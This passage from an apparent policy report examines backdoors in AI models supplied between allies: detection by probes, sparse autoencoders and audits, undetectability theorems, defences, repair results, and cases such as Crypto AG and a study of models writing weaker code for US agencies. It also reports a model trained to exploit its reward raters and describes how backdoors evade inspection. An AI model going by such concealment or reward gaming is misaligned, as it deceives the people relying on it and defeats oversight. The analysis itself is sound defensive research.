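Suppose there are only two units. Their average activity is (4, 1) when the model is about to do something harmful and (1, 1) when it isn't, so v is (3, 0). The point halfway between the two averages scores 7.5. A new input that produces activity of (5, 2) scores 15, which puts it clearly on the harmful side.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that researchers have used such probes on sleeper-agent models and reported an AUC above 99%. Some of the probes were built from general contrasts that did not contain the trigger, so their builders would not have needed to know it. But this result concerns the moment when the model misbehaves, so if the trigger never appears during an inspection, the probe has nothing to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to several similar methods, which need prompts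 that set off the backdoor. A recipient could still leave a probe running during operations as an alarm, if the supplier allows access to the network's internal activity.

Inspecting a model's attention has the same limitation. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), some parts of a backdoored model concentrate heavily on the trigger's tokens when the trigger is present. The model's attention looks normal on clean text.

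Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view. They are secondary networks that break a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. The features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that responds to the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working. The study also started with a known trigger.

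Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger from a known payload. They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would make it produce the payload, then checked which sparse-autoencoder features the change resembled. They wanted to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

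Høyheim and colleagues developed a method for a small military-style system, an intrusion detector, and presented it at a military communications conference in Bath in May 2026. Their network has about 10,500 weights and receives 121 facts about each connection, such as the highest "time-to-live" value among its packets. The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of the data by setting this value, normally between 62 and 64, to 66 and labelling the connection harmless, even if it was an attack. The resulting model was 99.4% accurate on clean data but recognised only about 5% of attacks with the trigger.

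To find the backdoor, they calculated how much each fact contributed to each decision. Their network uses the function that turns negative totals into zero. For any single input, some units are therefore switched off and the rest of the network is a simple sum. The contribution of fact j to decision i is

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ

where x is the value of the fact and β is the total effect of all the active paths that lead from it to the output. In the simplified digit network, the corner pixel has an effect of 0 while it is dark, because the trigger unit is off. When the pixel is fully bright, its effect is 40 and so is its contribution.

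The program then grouped decisions with similar contributions. It found two groups among the connections that the model had classified as harmless. The larger group had about 38,600 connections, only three of which had a time-to-live of 66. All 3,233 connections in the smaller group had that value. The groups differed most in the time-to-live's contribution to the decisions. An analyst would find that strange, since time-to-live is not normally a key sign of whether traffic is harmless. The researchers could then disable most of the backdoor by deleting the weights involved.

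Høyheim and colleagues connect their work to NATO's AI strategy, citing its principle of reliability and NATO's interest in AI for cyber defence. They argue that armed forces have little labelled data of their own and so may have to train on public data or adapt an existing model, either of which could introduce a backdoor. The researchers acknowledge three limits. The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a rule the network learned by accident, so an expert has to judge. The signal was weaker when the trigger involved two facts instead of one. They tested the method on only one simulated data set, with backdoors they had planted themselves.

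The method needs data that contains the trigger, which is a larger problem for a recipient. If an outsider poisoned public training data, the poisoned examples remain in it, but a dishonest supplier would delete them before handing the data over. The recipient could instead apply the method to its own records of what the detector has processed in service, but it would find the backdoor only after someone had used it.

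### Behavioural audits

A behavioural audit tests what the model does without looking inside it. For a classifier, auditors present ordinary inputs and then unusual ones, such as vehicles with odd markings or pictures taken in fog. For a language model, they ask about sensitive subjects, set up situations that might reveal a hidden preference, and look for answers that differ without a good reason. They can use another language model to hold thousands of these conversations.

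A planned set of tests can cover only the triggers its designers think of. Testing the vehicle classifier with markings in 20 shapes, 10 colours and 5 positions on 10 types of vehicle would take 10,000 pictures, and would catch the yellow diamond on the tank turret only if that shape, colour and position were all included. An audit is better suited to finding a hidden preference that affects many answers, but it may still need a clue, such as the politician's identity, which Lamerton and Roger gave their automated auditor.

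A 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic shows how much access can matter to an audit. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the programs that rate its answers during training, even when this made the answers worse. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

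Four teams are a very small sample, and the hidden objective had no specific trigger, so it was closer to a secret loyalty than to a backdoor. The successful teams also had two advantages, and the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed. This matters for allies because a supplier may share a model's weights but not the secret recordings used to train the model. The recipient would then have more access than the team that failed but less than the teams that succeeded.

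## What a clean result and a found trigger each prove

An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a backdoor had there been one. Computer scientists have proved that no practical inspection would find certain kinds of backdoor. The proof's scope depends on the inspector's access and the type of model, and its strongest version does not cover most networks in everyday use.

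### The undetectability theorem

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues compare two training procedures. An honest one produces a classifier h, and a dishonest one produces a classifier h* with a backdoor. Given a classifier, a detector D outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is

advantage = |Pr[D(h*) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. One that flags 10% of both has an advantage of zero, and its verdicts are worthless. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector that finishes in a feasible time has an advantage of practically zero. (Formally, the running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.)

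A backdoor is black-box undetectable if detectors that can only query the classifier cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if detectors cannot detect it even when they receive the full layout, all the weights and the training data.

The black-box result covers any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions quickly but cannot feasibly reverse them. Practically all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, so a recipient that doubted it would also have to doubt its encrypted radios. Under this assumption, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even for someone who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from such a reader, so an inspector might notice an unexplained part of the network but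 be unable to trigger it.

The white-box result gives a much stronger guarantee but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single layer between input and output, where the weights leading into that layer are random and stay fixed during training. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the other type, the proof assumes that no feasible program can detect a faint pattern hidden in a few unknown columns of very noisy data, a task called sparse PCA. No one has proved either assumption.

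Modern image classifiers and language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them, so the 2022 white-box result does not apply to them. Researchers have since tried to extend it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, frozen and much narrower than the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, then even a detector with unlimited time has an advantage of at most about

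√(m/n)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Compressing a million numbers to 100 would make this 0.01.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. That backdoor is well hidden, but it may give the supplier no advantage over a skilled outsider.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a 2026 preprint by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, claims a white-box guarantee for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, again based on sparse PCA. The guarantee is weaker than a cryptographer would want, because the proof shows that any feasible detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not how fast. Some of the backdoored models were up to 9 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The proof also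 compares the backdoored model with an honest one that has random noise added to its weights. If the supplier started from a public model, subtracting the original weights would still reveal the change.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to language models that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code does not reveal which of several equivalent versions it came from. They consider the technique far from practical, and even the models without backdoors in that work have to contain scrambled programs.

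A force that receives a sealed device or queries a hosted model therefore cannot rule out every backdoor by querying alone, however many tests it runs. But to trigger the backdoor in the theorem, whoever planted it has to make small, exact changes to the input. That is realistic for a document or a network packet, but much less so for a ship photographed from 10 kilometres away. Goldwasser and colleagues say the backdoor can be made to tolerate some noise, but their paper is mathematical and includes no trials with a camera. The theorem is thus most worrying for models that process text and network traffic, which are also the easiest to send a trigger to.

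A recipient with open weights is better off. No practical result shows that inspection must fail or must succeed on an ordinary deep network with many trained layers, though the TrojAI detectors often failed.

### Defences that do not need a verdict on the model

An outsider who can only poison data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor than a supplier does. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a planter who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples. If a certain number of labelled examples can teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn the same rule from the same number of examples by running the same training. The planter therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

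Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance level when the key was designed to be hard to learn.

This helps a recipient that has already suffered an attack and saved the inputs. It helps less if the recipient has only a clean inspection result, because the method needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. It also offers no guarantee against a dishonest supplier, who can write the weights directly.

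Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, move the inspection to the moment of use. The defender no longer has to judge the whole model, only whether the input in front of it has activated a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x*, as the trigger.
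3. The attacker builds a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

If computing time is no object, the defender's best chance of being right is about

1 − c × V × ε

and never less than one half. Here c is a constant, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions of that type can label in every possible way. The planter wants ε to be small, so that ordinary tests don't stumble on the backdoor, but a small ε also makes the defender's task easier.

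The defence trains several stand-ins on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then compares their majority vote with the model's answer to a new input. Suppose one ordinary picture in 100,000 triggers the backdoor in the ship classifier described earlier. If a stand-in is trained on 20,000 of the classifier's answers, there is about an 82% chance that its training data contains no example of the payload. If most of the stand-ins label a ship a warship and the classifier labels it a fishing boat, the crew should look again.

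Christiano and colleagues prove that a feasible defence exists for any type of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include obfuscation, that no feasible defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. Large neural networks are flexible enough to resemble this second class, though a particular network trained on ship photographs may be much easier to imitate.

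The more serious difficulty for a recipient is that the trigger in this game is random. Christiano and colleagues need that rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger would win too easily. But a real supplier does choose the trigger, and it could pick a kind of picture that the stand-ins would get wrong anyway, so that their vote agreed with the payload.

A third approach tries to make a backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers (going back to zero after some maximum, as a clock does) but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks P for

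(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calls to P, one for each bracket and one for the final sum. Because of the random number, P never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted for that question does no harm. If the errors are independent, at least one of the three calls goes wrong about 39% of the time. The user therefore repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the chance that most go wrong is about 1%.

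The method needs only black-box access, so it would work even on a sealed device. But it depends on knowing how the right answers to different questions are related. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a few other simple types, and nobody has a formula of that kind for recognizing a warship in a picture. They also describe their evidence as preliminary.

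The 2022 paper includes a rougher defence, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. This neutralises a trigger that is small compared with the noise. It would not neutralise an orange cross painted on a ship's side, and a supplier that knew how much noise the recipient would add could choose a larger trigger.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 2% of the models a recipient might be offered contain a backdoor, and the recipient's inspection flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented. Among 10,000 such models, the results would be as follows.

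| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has a backdoor | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Model has no backdoor | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |

Of the 8,840 models with a clean result, 20 (0.23%) have a backdoor, about a ninth of the rate before inspection. Of the 1,160 models that raise an alarm, 180 (15.5%) have a backdoor. Most alarms are false because clean models are so much more common, even though the inspection is right 90% of the time.

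A supplier that knows how the recipient inspects models can train a backdoored model to pass. If the detection rate falls to 30%, the inspection misses 140 of the 200 backdoored models, and a clean result lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.6%. If the backdoor is undetectable in the sense of the theorem, the inspection flags the backdoored model no more often than a clean one, and the risk after a clean result is still 2%.

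The general rule uses odds, the probability that there is a backdoor divided by the probability that there isn't. If d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

The multiplier is 0.11 when the detection rate is 90% and 0.78 when it is 30%. The recipient often won't know which rate applies. The lower rate seems the safer assumption if the suspect is a state, because many detectors are public and a state could test its model against them before delivery. The higher rate may be reasonable if the suspect is a careless outsider who poisoned some data without knowing who would use it.

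A second inspection helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If the two were independent and each had a 90% detection rate, two clean results would reduce the risk to 0.025%. Real methods often miss the same things, such as a payload that nobody thought to look for. Even so, Reese and colleagues found in two of the TrojAI rounds that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from any single team.

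The 2% is the least certain number in the calculation, because there are no public figures on how often states put backdoors in models for their allies. If it were 20% instead, a clean result from the better inspection would leave a 2.7% risk of a backdoor, and an alarm would mean a 69% chance of one. Two officials who trust the supplier to different degrees can therefore reasonably disagree about the model after reading the same inspection report.

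### When the inspection finds a trigger

An alarm may be only a suspicious score. A trigger that the recipient can demonstrate repeatedly is much better evidence, and it proves that the model has a dangerous rule. It doesn't prove that anyone planted the rule, because networks also pick up natural trojans, which nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds because most of its training pictures showed cows in fields.

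The TrojAI testers looked for signs of natural trojans in the clean models that detectors repeatedly misclassified. They took each team's best detector in each of 12 rounds and identified the clean models that at least half of the teams had flagged as backdoored. Over all 12 rounds, these were 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. In nine of the rounds, the share was between 4% and 14%. So when several inspectors agree that a model looks suspicious, they may all be reacting to the same feature of a clean model.

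The testers then compared these misjudged models with the other clean ones. In some rounds, many of the misjudged models had been trained on the same data. In one round on text models, half had been trained on a single collection of grocery reviews, out of 11 possible collections. The misjudged models had also tended to receive more adversarial training, so an honest supplier that hardens its model this way may make it look more suspicious.

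Reese and colleagues treat these models only as candidates for natural trojans. They had not confirmed that each one contained an exploitable weakness, and many models with the same training settings caused no false alarms. The 7% measures how often detectors wrongly agreed, not how common natural trojans are.

A supplier that planted a backdoor can blame a natural trojan by claiming that the model learned the rule by accident, and the recipient cannot refute this from the weights. A careful supplier might even choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary shortcut, such as a type of background, so that it can use this excuse. An innocent supplier may know that it planted nothing but be unable to explain how the rule got there, since nobody set the weights individually.

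Some triggers are harder to explain away than others. A network that treats any muddy vehicle as a tractor has probably seen too many muddy tractors. A network that calls a tank civilian only when it has a yellow diamond on its turret needs a better explanation, especially if no training picture contains a yellow diamond. The recipient can compare how likely the rule would be under each account:

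odds that someone planted it = odds before × (chance of such a rule if planted ÷ chance of such a rule by accident)

The recipient can estimate the last of these by repeating the training honestly, if the supplier hands over its data and code. It can train 20 new models from different random starting weights and test the trigger on each. If most of them respond, the data is enough to explain the rule, though somebody may have poisoned the data. If none of them does, the chance of getting the rule by accident from that data is probably below 14%. That result would count against the supplier, but the data it handed over could also have been incomplete for some innocent reason.

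A secret key would be much stronger evidence. Bogdanov and colleagues show that whoever holds the key to their backdoor can use it to prove they trained the model, because nobody else could feasibly produce such a key. If one leaked from the supplier's files and worked on the delivered model, accident would no longer be a believable explanation. A backdoor triggered by a simple phrase or a painted shape offers no such proof.

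Evidence of intent normally has to come from sources such as training logs, emails, a set of mislabelled pictures or an employee's testimony. That evidence may implicate an intruder or a single employee, and the recipient would still need to find out whether the supplier's government knew.

### Code that varied with the customer

A public comparison of language models illustrates how hard it is to infer intent from suspicious behaviour. In May 2026, the American government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen) and one American model, Claude, and described the results in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. China is a rival of the United States rather than an ally, but a country testing an ally's model would face the same problem of interpretation.

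The testers gave each model programming tasks and scored the security of the code with automatic analysis tools, pattern searches and another language model. They then gave the same tasks with a customer named, such as a US federal agency. They repeated the tests many times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The Chinese models wrote less secure code when the customer was the US government, and Qwen's code worsened the most, while Claude's improved.

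In other tests, the Chinese models refused tasks that concerned China, such as reviewing code for a database that tracks Chinese ships, but carried out similar tasks about the Russian military. This suggests that the models were not simply avoiding military subjects. According to a Booz Allen speaker, the American security company CrowdStrike had earlier tested whether DeepSeek would refuse prompts on subjects sensitive in China, including Taiwan, Tibet and the Uyghurs. A refusal is much less dangerous than flawed code, because the user can see it.

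Booz Allen acknowledges it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. One of its researchers compared the code to a castle wall with weak mortar rather than a secret gate. The flaws were common, such as poor encryption and openings for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. The models seem to have made ordinary mistakes more often rather than reliably produced a payload, so their behavior fits the definition of a backdoor poorly.

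The training data could explain the difference. If a model has learned from text in which the US government mostly appears in political disputes, mentioning the government may steer the model towards that kind of text and away from careful programming. Booz Allen's researchers observed something similar in models that write out their reasoning. After a mention of a federal agency, some of these models wrote up to 150 lines about what Chinese policy allowed before doing the programming task. Training meant to enforce political rules may have made the code worse as a side effect.

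Deliberate sabotage would also fit the results, and so would a hidden preference that nobody fully planned. More tests could help separate these explanations. If the code got just as bad when the customer was a French or Chinese ministry, distraction would be the more likely cause. If it got worse only for American agencies, and only in ways an attacker could use, sabotage would be more plausible, though a pattern in the training data could also produce that result.

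There are reasons to treat the study cautiously. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to the US government and recommends banning models like the ones it tested. In its summary, it admits that intent is unproven but also calls the flaws a kind of "tradecraft", which implies intent. A European researcher objected that real programmers don't tell a model who the customer is. Booz Allen replied that start-ups working on government contracts often do, which seems likely enough.

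The result for Claude deserves more attention from allies than it has had, because a model that writes better code for a US federal agency than for an unnamed customer may also write better code for that agency than for an allied ministry. Booz Allen treats the improvement as reassuring, and it probably reflects an association between government work and high standards. But an ally might well call the same gap suspicious in a model from a country it trusted less.

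### Removing a backdoor

A recipient that has found a trigger may want to repair the model and keep using it, whoever was responsible. TrojAI measured repairs with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) ÷ A₀ × (C₁ ÷ C₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the clean accuracies. If a repair reduces attack success from 98% to 7% and clean accuracy from 95% to 91%, its fidelity is 0.93 × 0.96, or 0.89. For a model with no backdoor, the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on the share of clean accuracy the model keeps.

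One set of tests on image classifiers compared simple pruning with two methods from a team at the research institute SRI. Both SRI methods compare the network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 clean reference pictures. One then rejects suspicious pictures, and the other corrects the activity.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
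|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning was a poor choice in these tests. It left the backdoor working about a quarter of the time, and pruned clean models were right only about half the time. A recipient that pruned every model from an ally as a precaution could ruin the clean ones.

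Correcting the activity worked very well, but under favourable conditions. SRI trained the method on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of which had patch triggers, so the training included many examples of that kind of backdoor. In a separate test, the attack still succeeded 18% of the time after the correction when the reference pictures were of the same kind as the model's own data, and 29% of the time when they were of a different kind. A military recipient may have few suitable pictures, and the supplier may have used a trigger that is not a patch. The method also acts on the network only as it runs, so the backdoor stays in the weights and would work again if someone copied the model to another system without the correction.

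Another TrojAI team tried to make the network forget the backdoor. Their method, SEAM, first retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels, until it can do neither its proper task nor the planted one. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled pictures. The model relearns its proper task from these pictures but has nothing from which to relearn the backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM did better than other leading methods on image and language tasks. SEAM still requires correctly labelled data, which the recipient may lack.

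Ordinary fine-tuning is less dependable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers on a few hundred clean pictures each. Attack success fell from 80% to 3% on one classifier of house numbers, but stayed above 99% on two classifiers of everyday objects, even after 20 passes through the data. The clean accuracy of one of those two rose from 74% to 79% after a single pass, regaining most of what it had lost, so a recipient that looked only at clean accuracy would have thought the repair was working.

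Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a planter can go further and convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that standard training cannot change, because the gradient of the loss is zero for every weight. No amount of fine-tuning would then remove the backdoor. The recipient would at least have a warning, since a model that never improves with training is plainly abnormal.

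Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is an unsolved scientific problem. The TrojAI testers could measure how often attacks still succeeded because they had planted the triggers themselves. A recipient can measure this only for the triggers it has found, and a supplier that planted one backdoor may have planted another.

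## Why an ally might plant a backdoor, and why it might not

The fourth premise is that a supplier may want to plant a backdoor in a model for an ally. Laboratory experiments cannot test this premise because it is about intentions. There is no public case of a government planting such a backdoor, so the available evidence is what a supplier would gain or lose by doing so and how allied governments have behaved with other equipment.

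### What the supplier might fear

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that states fear both abandonment, in which an ally leaves, changes sides or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a war over interests they don't share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, because a state that commits itself firmly to keep an ally then finds it harder to stay out of that ally's wars. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the use of AI by coalitions, traces both fears to allies keeping their own priorities even when they face a common threat.

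A supplier might want to stop the recipient from using a model against the supplier or its other partners. Greece and Turkey are both NATO members and have come close to fighting each other several times. A country that supplied both with targeting models might want to keep each from using its model against the other's ships. The supplier's main concern would be entrapment, in which a war between two of its partners draws it in.

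An ally that fears abandonment might plant a backdoor to keep leverage in case the alliance breaks. In the 1970s the United States sold Iran F-14 fighters, then among its most advanced aircraft. After the 1979 revolution, a hostile government took them over and flew them for decades. A supplier might want a way to make its equipment fail if that happened again.

Gathering intelligence helps with both fears, because a state that can read its ally's secrets may learn early that the ally is about to change sides or start a war. Protecting technology from capture or resale has little to do with either fear, since even a loyal ally can lose a drone behind enemy lines.

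| Motive | Fear | What the payload might do | Alternative without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent use against the supplier or its partners | Entrapment | Ignore certain countries' ships or vehicles | A disclosed rule in the model, or a condition of sale |
| Keep leverage if the alliance breaks | Abandonment | Make the model fail on a signal | Access withdrawal |
| Gather intelligence | Both | Add weaknesses to software the recipient writes | Host the model and read the queries |
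| Protect captured or resold technology | Neither | Make the model fail in the wrong hands | Encrypted weights in a locked device |

Each motive has a less risky alternative to a backdoor, though the alternatives don't always work as well. For instance, the recipient can refuse a disclosed rule or try to remove it.

A backdoor could also bring about what the supplier fears. A recipient that found it would have good reason to fear abandonment and look for another supplier, which would weaken the alliance.

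### Crypto AG

The best-documented case of governments rigging equipment for sale to allies is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The fullest public account is Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), a Washington Post investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF. It draws on an internal CIA history and another compiled by German intelligence officials.

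The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970 and hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein. The rigging had begun some years earlier, under an understanding with the founder, Boris Hagelin. Cipher machines of this kind mix a message with a stream of characters that should be random. Designers at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, produced streams that looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency to break them. The machines still passed any check a customer was likely to make.

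More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. According to Miller, the Americans' willingness to spy on all but their closest allies dismayed their German partners, and the targets included the NATO members Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation worked better against friends and neutrals than against the main adversaries.

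The secret came out slowly. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982, in which the United States passed decrypted Argentine messages to Britain. The company sent a representative, who blamed an old device and insisted that the main product was still unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the rigging, but after his release he made his suspicions public. Several customers, including Italy, cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon started buying again.

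The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993 because it thought the risk of exposure had become too great. The *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed investigation in 1995, but the CIA kept the company until 2018, when it was broken up and sold. The 2020 investigation was the first to confirm the story fully, almost 50 years after the purchase. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that the company was owned by foreign services and exported weak machines.

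In the Crypto AG case, a democratic state rigged security equipment used by its own treaty allies for decades. However, its purpose was to eavesdrop. The machines never failed in battle or gave false answers, and they had no trigger, because the NSA could intercept messages whenever it liked. The customers also thought they were buying from a neutral country, whereas a force that accepts a model from an allied government would know whom to blame if it found a backdoor.

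### The F-35 "kill switch"

The dispute over the F-35, an American fighter that many allied air forces fly, shows that allies can suspect a backdoor even when none has been found. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence. European politicians and commentators began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35s it had sold to their countries, perhaps through a hidden "kill switch". Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, publicly regretted supporting Denmark's purchase. He said he could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Danish weapons.

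The F-35 Joint Program Office, the American-led body that manages the aircraft for all its users, denied that any kill switch existed. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said that he had no indication that anyone could ground the aircraft this way and that the F-35 was not remote-controlled. Switzerland's defence ministry said that it would not need American consent to fly its F-35s. No critic produced a device, a piece of code or a witness to show that a kill switch existed.

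The denials did not remove a more ordinary dependence on the United States. The F-35 recognises what it detects by using mission data files, which describe the radar signals and other features of threats in a region. Most users rely on laboratories in the United States to prepare these files. They also rely on American software updates, an American-run maintenance system and a shared pool of spare parts. An air force that lost all of this could still fly its F-35s the next day, but the aircraft would gradually become harder to keep flying and worse at recognising new threats.

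*The Sovereignty Illusion*, a December 2026 brief from the think tank SAGE International Australia, makes the general point that owning military equipment is different from controlling what it can do. The F-35 case is therefore weak evidence that allies plant hidden switches. If anything, it suggests they seldom need to, because a supplier with this much control over updates and parts gains little from one. The same reasoning applies to an AI model only if the recipient depends on the supplier as much after delivery as an F-35 buyer does.

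### Reasons not to plant one

Most of the case against planting a backdoor comes down to cost. Let p be the chance that the supplier ever wants to use the backdoor, s the chance that it works, B the benefit if it does, e the chance of exposure and C the cost of exposure. Planting the backdoor pays if

p × s × B > e × C

Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 5% chance that it will ever need to deceive this ally, the backdoor works 20% of the time, as in the invented patrol-aircraft example, and the chance of exposure is 10%. Planting the backdoor would then be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than ten times the harm from exposure. The threshold is much lower for a rigged cipher machine, because the supplier uses the weakness every day. If the chance of needing it (p) is 1, the chance of it working (s) is 0.9, and the chance of exposure is still 10%, the benefit need only be more than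 about a ninth of the harm. This may be why the best-documented precedent involves spying rather than sabotage.

Getting caught putting a backdoor into one ally's model could badly hurt a supplier's exports, because every other customer would have a reason to doubt its products, including aircraft and missiles that have nothing to do with AI. Yet Crypto AG's history suggests that customers don't always react that strongly. Some of its customers had no good alternative, and others accepted a plausible excuse. The supplier of an AI model would have an even better excuse, because it could call the trigger a natural trojan. The threat of lost exports is also weaker for a state that expects a war and cares more about winning it than about later sales.

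Secrecy is another difficulty. If each person who knows has a small chance r of revealing the secret in any year, the chance that n people keep it for t years is roughly

(1 − r)ⁿᵗ

With r at 0.1%, 100 people would keep a secret for 20 years about 14% of the time, while three people would keep it about 94% of the time. Crypto AG needed managers, mathematicians and engineers, and not all of them cooperated. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. He had apparently fixed the weakness while visiting a dissatisfied customer. The operation continued even though he and others had guessed the truth.

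Planting a backdoor in a model takes fewer people, as Mada's one-person experiment showed. The difficulty of keeping it secret is a stronger objection to using it, because someone has to paint the marking or send the phrase that triggers it, and the commander who benefits has to know what the model will do. Telling only three people about the backdoor may prevent leaks but also make it useless in a crisis.

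An enemy might also find the flaw and use it. The best warning is the case of Juniper Networks, whose products intruders altered. Besides adding the secret password, the intruders changed a single constant in the random-number generator that protected customers' encrypted traffic. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway and colleagues, 2016) explains that whoever chose this constant could predict the generator's output and read the traffic. Many cryptographers believe that the NSA deliberately designed the generator with this weakness. If they are right, the intruders took over someone else's backdoor by replacing the constant with their own.

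If an enemy learned how to trigger the backdoor, a supplier whose troops fight beside the recipient's would suffer too. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that require a secret key, which would reduce the danger, but an enemy could steal the key. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, which would be harder to set off by chance or in testing. Neither precaution helps much when the trigger is a shape on a vehicle, since an enemy that captured a drone could search its model's weights at leisure.

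The strongest reason not to plant a backdoor seems to be that a supplier can gain leverage by withdrawing access instead, without having to keep a secret. It can restore access once it gets what it wants, and it can openly threaten withdrawal, which is impossible with a hidden backdoor.

But withdrawing access works poorly on a model that the recipient already runs on its own computers. The weights don't wear out, so the model will keep performing as well on familiar inputs. A sonar classifier would fall behind only as new submarines appeared, and a recipient that could fine-tune it might not fall behind at all. Withdrawal therefore becomes a weaker substitute for a backdoor as the recipient depends less on the supplier's updates. It also warns the recipient, and it cannot make the model give a false answer when the supplier chooses. A state planning for a clash with its ally would still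 have a use for a backdoor.

These considerations make a backdoor a poor choice for a supplier that only wants ordinary influence over a friendly government. They are less reassuring if the supplier seriously expects the alliance to end, or if the payload would be useful every day, as with a coding assistant that quietly weakened the recipient's software. Such an assistant would be the closest thing in AI to a rigged cipher machine.

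### An honest ally that someone else has penetrated

None of these restraints applies to an enemy that gets into the supplier's systems. Such an enemy loses no exports if the backdoor is discovered, and it may want to ruin the supplier's reputation.

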